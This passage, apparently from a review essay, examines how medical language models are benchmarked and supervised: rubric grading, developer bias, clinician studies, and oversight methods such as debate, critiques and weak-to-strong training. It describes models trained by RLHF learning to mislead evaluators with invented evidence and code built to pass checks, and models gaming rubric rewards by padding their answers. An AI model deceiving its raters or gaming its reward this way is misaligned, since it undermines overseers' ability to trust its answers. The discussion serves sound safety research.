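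Strictness matters less for ranking models. Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model on physicians' marks, which raised its agreement with the two groups to 0.84 and 0.81. The small model and GPT-5.1 agreed on four of the top five models.

### Errors that no criterion covers

A rubric can penalise only errors its writers anticipated. If Answer B in the worked example had advised borrowing a relative's blood thinner instead of skipping the check-up, it would have scored 16 out of 20, or 80%. That advice is more dangerous, but no criterion covers it. The *ClinConsensus* rubrics have no negative points and weight every criterion equally. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't replace a full safety audit.

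Adding a general criterion such as "contains no dangerous advice" only partly solves this, because the grader still has to find the danger without help, as a rater in a preference study would. Rubrics work much better for omissions, because a grader that wouldn't notice a missing warning can check for it once a criterion names it.

Another way to catch unexpected errors is to have physicians read the whole answer. Before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had physicians try it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work. The physicians rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. The same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. The two figures are compatible because the tasks were different and because an answer can be safe and accurate but still miss many of a rubric's criteria. The 99.6% figure also doesn't count errors the physicians failed to notice.

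### A developer's test of its own models

OpenAI wrote both benchmarks, provides the graders and sells some of the tested models. It also uses them to measure its progress in health, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. Even if no test question leaks into training, a company that keeps checking its models against the same criteria will tend to choose changes that raise their scores. It could also train models directly on the rubric scores.

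There is some sign that OpenAI's models have an advantage on HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI developed. In *InclusionMed*'s runs of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3 on treatment tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.4 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.5. On PhysicianBench, in which models carry out tasks in simulated patient records, Astra completed 46% of cases, while the Claude models completed 61% and 62%. PhysicianBench tests different skills, though, so Astra may be better at answering questions than at using medical software.

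OpenAI defends the benchmark by saying that anyone can inspect and run it, and that OpenAI's models also rank highly on tests by others, such as Stanford's MedHELM. Independent runs guard against misreported results, but they can't correct for criteria that suit one company's style, because they use the same criteria and grader. A better defence is that Claude Opus 4.7, a model from another company, also scored above physicians, though its lead was small.

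Outsiders can tune a system to the benchmark too. TietAI, where Cruz and Rey-Blanco work, built a system from Google's Gemini models and 14 medical tools. The system scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as grader, above the 59.0 scored by ChatGPT for Clinicians. Cruz and Rey-Blanco gave it special instructions for three specialties, chosen partly because it was losing many points in them, so some of the gain may be specific to this test.

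In their work, the system's score also depended on technical choices. It rose to 65.9 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the grading. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the user asks a follow-up question, such as a request for a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet. A commonly used test program gives the model only the last message, so the model has to make the table without knowing which diet. Including the whole conversation raised the system's score by five to six points. Differences of this size between companies' results therefore mean little, and LLM Reference warns against comparing OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's.

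### General models against clinical tools

All of these objections came up when researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, compared general models with products made for clinicians. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on 500 exam questions and 500 HealthBench prompts. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the only grader, GPT-5 scored 97.0%, UpToDate 75.2% and OpenEvidence 74.3%.

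Nature Medicine published a revised version in June 2026. In the article's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected to "epistemic circularity", because an OpenAI model had come first on an OpenAI benchmark with an OpenAI grader, and no physician had read the answers blind. In response, Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the GPT-4.1 grader with a majority vote of three models from different companies and added a test with physicians.

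That test used 100 questions that clinicians had asked the hospital's private GPT system during their work. Twelve clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians rated each answer. The table compares the average scores with the revised HealthBench results reported in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

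| System | Clinicians' rating (1–4) | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 77.0% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | Not tested |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 61.3% |

The general models beat the clinical tools by both methods, so the circularity can't explain their whole lead. It might explain GPT's lead over the other general models. GPT-5.2 was almost nine points ahead of Gemini on HealthBench, but clinicians rated the two about the same. The two comparisons also used different questions, so this is only suggestive.

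The revision again shows how much a score depends on the grader. The clinical tools' HealthBench scores fell by 12 and 14 points between the two versions, probably because the new graders were stricter, as the team had apparently reused the tools' earlier answers.

All 12 clinicians ranked the three general models above both clinical tools on average. They agreed only slightly more than chance on individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20), but their scores were usually within one point of each other. Each clinician rated about 150 answers, enough for individual quirks to average out, so the ratings are good evidence about which system is better overall, though they don't reliably show whether a particular answer is good.

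The clinicians could also add notes, which don't depend on a list of criteria. In the 101 notes on low-scoring answers, missing clinical content came up 55 times, missing safety information 33 times and factual errors 20 times. OpenEvidence had the most problems, with 52, and Gemini the fewest, with 8.

### The dispute

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), one of its charges was that the general models had been trained on the public benchmarks. That is a fair objection to the exam and HealthBench results, but not to the clinicians' ratings, because the hospital's questions had never been public. UpToDate objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce a test on such a small private sample, and that the test lacked a rigorous clinical standard. The team had released its scoring guide and some sample questions, but not the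 full set. Keeping questions private keeps them out of training data but makes the result harder to check.

OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had sought access to its system to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results. The 2025 version lists several interests, including Oermann's consulting for Google, which makes Gemini. Such interests could affect which questions and systems researchers choose, but they are unlikely to affect clinicians who don't know whose answer they are rating.

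Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, found the clinicians' ratings among its most compelling parts, but noted that overall ratings favour fluent, conversational models. A reviewer suggested matching the answers' length or format, but Vishwanath and colleagues declined because clinicians see these differences in practice. Keeping them makes sense for choosing a product, but leaves it unclear how much of the general models' lead came from presentation.

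Another preprint soon reached the opposite result. It used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*. A panel of 149 physicians, matched to the questions by specialty, compared the answers blind. They rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five axes, including source quality and how easily a reader could verify the answer. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence helped collect the data and paid the raters.

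iatroX offers a rival product, but its main explanation for the conflict is plausible. Each study took its questions from people who were already using one of the competing kinds of system. Physicians who want a citation may go to OpenEvidence, while those with a complicated problem may prefer a general chatbot. The axes also differed, and they favoured a tool built around citations in the second study. The specialists in the second study may have been better judges, but payment from OpenEvidence makes the first study more independent on this point. A fairer test would mix questions from both sources and have specialists rate the answers on both sets of axes, with neither company paying them.

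### Leaving out the physicians

*InclusionMed* compares 22 models but, like these two studies and *MedArena*, has no physician baseline. Researchers have practical reasons to omit one, since physicians' answers are expensive and a hospital choosing between two products needs to know which is better, not whether both beat an unaided physician.

*InclusionMed* dropped the original HealthBench because it no longer separated current models well. The standard deviation of eight models' scores was four points or less. If a replacement benchmark has no physicians' answers, readers can't tell whether a score of 60 is better or worse than a physician would achieve. With HealthBench Professional, researchers can compare a new model's score with the physicians' 43.7, as long as the tasks, grader and length adjustment stay the same. If the grader changes, someone has to mark the physicians' answers again.

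## Supervising a model whose answers experts prefer

The preference studies seem to support the argument that training on physicians' judgements will stop improving the model and may make it worse. According to this argument, physicians can't write better answers for the model to imitate, because they prefer its answers to other physicians' answers, and people who can't write a better answer can't reliably judge one.

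Several good studies support the claim that physicians rate model answers above physicians' own, at least for answers that physicians write under ordinary conditions. The rest of the argument depends on what physicians' examples taught these models, how often raters catch errors, and how well physicians perform when they work with a model.

### What clinicians' examples taught the models

The 40 clinician-written examples used to create Med-PaLM did not change the underlying network and were too few to add much medical knowledge. Yet on 140 other questions, the share of long-form answers that raters judged to show correct recall of medical knowledge rose from 76.3% to 95.4%, so the examples must mainly have changed how the model used the knowledge it already had.

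Med-PaLM 2's developers changed the network itself, using a much larger set of training data. Singhal and colleagues list its contents:

| Training data | Examples | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US exam questions) | 10,178 | 37.5% |
| MedMCQA (Indian exam questions) | 182,822 | 37.5% |
| Consumer questions with long-form answers | 64 | 25% |

The 193,000 exam questions made up three quarters of the mix and the 64 long-form examples made up one quarter. Each long-form example therefore had about 1,000 times the weight of an average exam question. The team chose these proportions by trying different ones.

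Sixty-four answers can teach a model how long an answer should be, what kinds of information to include and when to recommend a doctor, but not much medicine, however often it sees them. The exam questions may have taught it some, but most of its medical knowledge probably came from the enormous amount of text the base model was trained on. Results for the earlier Flan-PaLM fit this explanation. Singhal and colleagues found that its smallest version scored 35.4% on MedQA and its largest 60.3% with the same type of prompt.

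An early version of AMIE had the same 64 long-form answers in its training data. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) also trained it on exam questions, medical conversations and summaries of patient records. They then tested it on 302 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, none of which were in this training data. Its ten suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 59.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for unaided physicians. The model clearly hadn't learned how to solve those cases from the clinicians who wrote the 64 answers.

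Demonstrations seem to teach mostly the form of an answer, while the knowledge comes from elsewhere, though this is an inference from the numbers. A direct test would have raters compare long-form answers from the consumer version of Med-PaLM 2 with those from the variant trained only on exam questions.

If demonstrations teach form, they can also teach bad habits. A model trained to write exactly like the baseline physicians would learn to write 60-word answers that omit what theirs omitted, and it would win only half of its comparisons with them.

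Some physicians' answers may still be worth imitating. Med-PaLM's examples were probably better than the baseline answers, because the clinicians had discarded the weak ones. Specialists' answers also did better than Med-PaLM 2's in the small hospital pilot. But a developer in 2026 can't assume that an answer is worth imitating just because a physician wrote it.

### Judging an answer one couldn't have written

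People can sometimes judge answers they couldn't have written, as McDuff and colleagues' scoring illustrates. Unaided physicians listed the right diagnosis in only about a third of cases. But the specialists who scored the lists had the full case reports, including the confirmed diagnosis and an expert's discussion of the alternatives, so they only had to check whether the diagnosis was on the list. An automated grader produced broadly similar results.

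Those specialists had an answer key, which raters in preference training usually don't. A physician rating an answer about atrial fibrillation has to recall the correct answer or look it up. Judging is still easier than writing in one important way, because a rater can recognise a useful warning that they wouldn't have thought to include. Physicians could improve 2024 models' answers even though they wrote worse ones unaided. But a rater who recognises an answer's strengths can still miss its flaws.

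### When raters' votes teach the error

Suppose a rater compares two answers about a drug. One is correct, and the other explains more but gives a dangerous dose. The rater notices the wrong dose with probability 0.4 and then picks the correct answer. Otherwise, the rater picks the one that explains more.

The correct answer therefore wins 40% of the time. Under the reward model's formula, the difference in r between the two answers is the logarithm of the odds:

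r(correct) − r(wrong) = ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ −0.41

Training a language model for a higher r will then favour the answer with the wrong dose. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because it only measures the −0.41 more precisely.

Majority voting reduces accuracy when each rater picks the correct answer only 40% of the time. If three such raters judge independently, the chance that at least two are correct is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%. With eleven raters, the chance of a correct majority falls to about 25%.

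| Chance that one rater notices the error | Difference in r | Majority of three picks the correct answer | At least one of three notices the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | 10% | 49% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 35% | 78% |
| 60% | +0.41 | 65% | 94% |
| 80% | +1.39 | 90% | 99% |

A small change in how often raters notice the error can reverse the result. Raters who notice it 60% of the time still get 40% of comparisons wrong, but the reward model learns to score the correct answer higher. A language model trained hard enough against that reward model could then give the correct dose nearly every time, more often than any of its raters would. If raters notice the error 40% of the time, the same training could produce the wrong dose nearly every time.

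The turning point can be below 50%. If raters who miss the error choose the fuller answer only three quarters of the time, the turning point is a catch rate of one third. Real catch rates may well be near that level, since at most 35% of physicians in the Biro study noticed each planted error.

The example also assumes that the reward model can detect a wrong dose. If it can't, it will give a full answer the same r whether the dose is right or wrong. The language model will learn to write fuller answers, but training won't discourage wrong doses.

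The last column of the table shows that with a catch rate of 40%, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three raters notices the error, but the majority usually outvotes that person. Developers could instead ask raters to write down any serious error they find, and have the others check it. This would work much better than voting as long as raters accept correct objections and reject mistaken ones. Only one of five physicians flagged the misconception about skin thickness in Med-PaLM 2's answer, and one person with a good source might have persuaded the other four.

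### Can preference training make wrong answers more convincing?

In the example above, raters fail to reject a wrong answer that already exists. Worse, training could teach a model to write wrong answers that raters find harder to reject.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* on questions about long stories and on programming problems. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training. The researchers trained models to earn high automatic scores meant to stand in for human judgement. People then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge each program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after the training.

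| Task and source of the training score | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, people's ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after training, but those answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the checks evaluators tended to run. Evaluators spent at least as much time on these answers as on those from before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

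These results are less alarming than they look because the training was unrealistic. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained, so the language model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model hadn't seen the story at all and could reward answers only for sounding right.

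When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer found the reward rising while accuracy fell. They reran only the story task with general chatbot preferences, and didn't repeat the tests with people. Even so, the size of the effect Wen and colleagues reported is probably weak evidence about ordinary preference training.

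The faulty setup is still informative about medicine because a reward model without the story is in much the same position as a generalist who doesn't know that a drug is now considered unsafe. Both lack the fact that decides whether an answer is right. The corrected experiment suggests that training can improve accuracy when the judge has the necessary information. Wen and colleagues' comparison supports this, since a model trained on true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong.

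*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that, on pairs of answers that differed in surface features, reward models trained to predict human preferences disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. In the preference data, these features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices but −0.12 with people's. A reward model can therefore learn to score a style higher than its raters would, so a developer needs to check the reward model as well as the raters.

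### Physicians working with a model

If physicians can recognise a model's good suggestions and reject its bad ones, a physician with the model should do better than the model alone. Three trials compared the two.

McDuff and colleagues gave each of their 302 cases to two physicians with similar experience. Both first listed up to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using web search and other references, while the other could also question AMIE. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 44.4% of cases for physicians with search, 51.7% for physicians with AMIE, and 59.1% for AMIE alone.

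AMIE helped physicians more than the final difference of about seven points between the AMIE and search groups suggests. After using AMIE, physicians added the correct diagnosis in 73 cases and lost it in 11. After using search, they added it in 37 and lost it in 12. These counts imply that the AMIE group started at about 31% and the search group at about 36%, so AMIE added about 21 points and search about 8.

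AMIE's standard list contained the right diagnosis in about 21 more cases than the lists of the physicians who used it. In at least that many cases, either the physician rejected the right diagnosis or the conversation never produced it. Physicians said in interviews that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE in the wrong direction. They also tended to stick to their first list, and asking them to write one before using AMIE may have made this worse.

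The trial of management decisions mentioned earlier had a different result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to work on five written cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, and those without it scored 35.7%. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

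A 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning, also led by Goh, had found a much larger gap, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The researchers suggested that physicians had written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions, but didn't test either explanation.

| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
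|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues, diagnosis in the top ten | 44.4% (with search) | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Goh's 2024 trial, diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025), management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

Physicians with the model did not score higher than the model alone in any of the three studies. The management trial comes closest to an exception, but it included only 25 answers from GPT-4 alone. The difference between GPT-4 and the physicians who used it could plausibly have been as much as seven to nine points in either direction. The trial's scoring guide also gave points for correct statements but did not subtract any for wrong ones, so physicians could not raise their scores by removing a dangerous suggestion from GPT-4's advice.

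These models are old, but newer ones haven't obviously improved the combination of physician and model. In the NOHARM study, generalists using GPT-5.4 still scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

### What this means for sandwiching

The trial by McDuff and colleagues has much of the structure of a sandwiching experiment, though they weren't studying scalable oversight. On their own, the generalists did worse than the model. Specialists with the full case reports knew more than either and checked the results. The question was how close the generalists could get to the specialists' standard by using the model.

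A sandwiching method should at least do better than accepting the model's answer. The generalists failed by that standard, since copying AMIE's list would have given them 59.1%.

A person and a model working together can be right more often than either alone, even if nobody judges the model's work. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest. If the model is right 75% of the time on both kinds of question, the team will be right 82.5% of the time (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75). The person has added knowledge but hasn't caught any errors on unfamiliar questions. If the model is right 95% of the time, the team will be right 96.5% of the time, so the person adds almost nothing.

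Something like this may explain an encouraging early result. When Bowman and colleagues ran their sandwiching trial in 2022, people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data. On questions of factual knowledge, participants were less likely to be right when they had talked to the model for more than one turn. People may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer otherwise. (Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that talking did any damage.)

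Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with GPT-4. In one, 192 people answered questions outside their expertise, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but not more accurate overall. In the other experiment, people checked the model's long answers online, and some also had research guidance from the model. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

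The first experiment is more promising for training than for answering questions. A developer already has the model's answers, so raters help mainly by finding the wrong ones. A method that helps them do this could improve training even if their overall accuracy stayed the same, as long as they didn't reject too many correct answers.

Recchia and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. People and AI together usually outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This suggests that pairing a physician with a superior model may not be enough to supervise it, though most of the experiments tested older systems.

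All three medical trials are limited as tests of supervision because they asked physicians to answer cases with a model's help. A physician may be better at checking a finished answer than at writing one with a chatbot open. The dermatology study of CORA was a closer test, because physicians saw a finished answer and judged its sources. When CORA was wrong, the physicians' final answer was right only about a third of the time.

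### Using specialists where they change the result

Specialist raters, whom Singhal and colleagues recommended after the hospital pilot, are the most direct remedy for a low catch rate. Developers may not need them for every comparison. In the example with the wrong dose, suppose that specialists notice the error 80% of the time and generalists 40%. If specialists judge more than a quarter of the comparisons, the correct answer wins more than half of them, and the reward model learns to score it higher. The specialists' judgements have to cover the same kinds of error, because even a large number of cardiologists' ratings won't correct a mistake about eye drops.

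Agreement among a model's repeated answers can help identify which questions to send to specialists. In the first Med-PaLM study, Singhal and colleagues had Flan-PaLM answer each exam question 41 times and used agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. When they set aside the 45% of questions with the least agreement, the model got 82.5% of the rest right. Its score on all the questions was 67.6%, so it must have been right on only about half of those set aside. A specialist reviewing those would find roughly three times as many errors per question as in the rest.

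This method misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. Flan-PaLM was wrong on 17.5% of the questions where its answers agreed most. Agreement is also harder to measure for long-form answers than for multiple-choice ones. Specialists would therefore also need to see a random sample.

### Critiques and debate

A model can also look for errors and show them to the rater. Suppose the rater in the earlier example catches 40% of wrong doses alone, a second model points out 70% of those the rater missed, and the rater confirms 80% of these warnings. The rater then catches 74% overall (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80), which is easily enough to make the reward favor the better answer. False warnings about sound answers would reduce the benefit.

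Earlier research on summaries and code found that model-written critiques help people find flaws, although the critiques also include some flaws that don't exist. In medicine, the closest evidence so far is the trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which traffic-light signals improved physicians' scores. The signals showed physicians which advice to distrust, but not what was wrong with it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. The stronger model answered programming or logic problems, another model agreed or disagreed with each answer, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison setup, the judge heard only the first model defend its answer.

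The critic made the judge's verdicts more accurate in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and had no effect on accuracy. The judge in those two also checked the answer itself far less often when it had a critic.

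A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This is useful for medicine because a physician can read one short objection much faster than a long exchange. A developer can test the critic in advance by measuring whether it finds planted errors that physicians miss. Physicians still need to check the critic's objections against a guideline, or they will defer to the critic instead of the model that wrote the answer.

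In the original form of debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model that was assigned the wrong answer half the time. A medical model wouldn't be assigned a wrong answer in practice, so this comparison may make debate look better than it is.

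Elasky and colleagues note that debate has helped most when the judge couldn't see the relevant evidence. Medical raters often lack such evidence. In the melanoma case from the NOHARM study, a generalist might accept the detailed plan for a slower infusion until another model quoted the guidance to stop the drug. Debate is therefore more promising for medicine than the programming results suggest, provided the rater can verify that the quotation is genuine. Elasky and colleagues did not test medical questions, and they leave open whether their results extend to tasks that a program can't score.

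Stronger models may also be harder to supervise by any of these methods. A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, compared several forms of oversight in four games. Debate succeeded most often at a given difference in ability between supervisor and model, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

### Rubric scores as a reward

Developers can also train a model directly on rubric scores, because a model grader can apply physicians' criteria to as many answers as training needs. In the earlier example, if one criterion subtracts enough points for the wrong dose, the correct answer will get the higher reward even if most physicians would miss the error.

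A model trained on these criteria will learn to satisfy them in whatever way the grader accepts, and errors that no criterion covers won't lower its score. The management trial by Goh and colleagues shows how a reasonable scoring guide could become a poor reward. The guide didn't penalise wrong answers, and longer answers scored about 0.3 points higher per 100 characters. This was acceptable for comparing two groups of physicians, especially since the researchers also adjusted for length. But a model trained on the same scores could raise its reward by listing every plausible treatment.

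*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that clinicians can't review text as fast as models produce it, so a small number of their judgements may be used to calibrate a model grader that scores thousands of answers. But once those scores are used to select or train a model, the grader becomes part of the intervention it was meant to evaluate. The paper recommends requiring the grader to meet preset thresholds for detecting clinically important errors.

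Average agreement with physicians isn't enough to show that a grader is fit for training a model. A grader could agree with physicians on 95% of answers and still miss every dangerous dose, because dangerous doses are rare. Developers also need a test that played no part in the training, such as having blinded specialists rate whole answers. If the grader's scores keep rising and the specialists' ratings don't, the model is probably learning to raise its score without giving better answers.

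### Known diagnoses and patient outcomes

A model can be trained on confirmed diagnoses, which don't depend on how convincing an answer sounds. McDuff and colleagues' training data included 218 conversations between clinicians and patients with a known diagnosis, and published cases could provide many more examples. This training can work well for the part of an answer that names the disease, but it gives no direct signal about the rest.

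Patient outcomes are closer to what matters than physicians' ratings are, but they are a slow and noisy signal. Suppose that 1% of patients suffer serious harm after the correct advice and 2% after the wrong advice. Suppose also that developers take two patients, randomly choose which one gets the correct advice and which gets the wrong advice, and prefer the answer whose patient does better.

- In about 97% of pairs, the two patients have the same outcome, almost always no serious harm.
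- In about 2%, only the patient with the wrong advice comes to harm.
- In about 1%, only the patient with the correct advice does.

A thousand pairs would give about 30 informative comparisons, of which about ten would favour the wrong answer. Most would still favour the better answer, unlike the judgments of raters who catch 40% of errors. But it would be unethical to keep giving patients advice known to be worse, and the model's answers change far too quickly during training for such trials. Outcome data are more useful for checking a finished model and for learning which kinds of advice raters misjudge.

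### Strong models and weak labels

The most optimistic reply to the supervision argument is that a strong model may learn the right lesson from flawed labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by using a weak model in place of human supervisors. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. With an adjusted training method, GPT-4 did much better than the weak model on language tasks and came close to GPT-3.5's performance. The results were considerably weaker for predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, the task most like medical preference training.

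Med-PaLM 2 looks like an informal medical example of the same effect. It had only 64 clinician-written examples, which were surely imperfect, yet raters preferred its answers to those of other physicians. The parallel isn't exact, because nobody compared the model's answers with those examples.

A strong model can outperform its supervisors when their mistakes are scattered. If physicians mislabel different answers for different reasons, the simplest pattern in their labels may still be correct medicine. But if they all reward the same outdated dose, that dose is part of the pattern. The raters who caught 60% of errors differed from those who caught 40% in the same way. A more capable model may learn the shared mistake more accurately.

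A medical test could train one copy of a model on generalists' labels and another on specialists' labels, and have a separate panel check both. The standard measure is the share of the gap that the weaker labels recover:

share recovered = (model trained on generalists' labels − generalists) / (model trained on specialists' labels − generalists)

If generalists identify the better answer 60% of the time, the model trained on their labels 70%, and the one trained on specialists' labels 80%, the share is one half. An average could hide a dangerous failure, so the panel should also report results separately for questions where most generalists chose the wrong answer, since a model that had only learned to copy generalists would get those wrong too.
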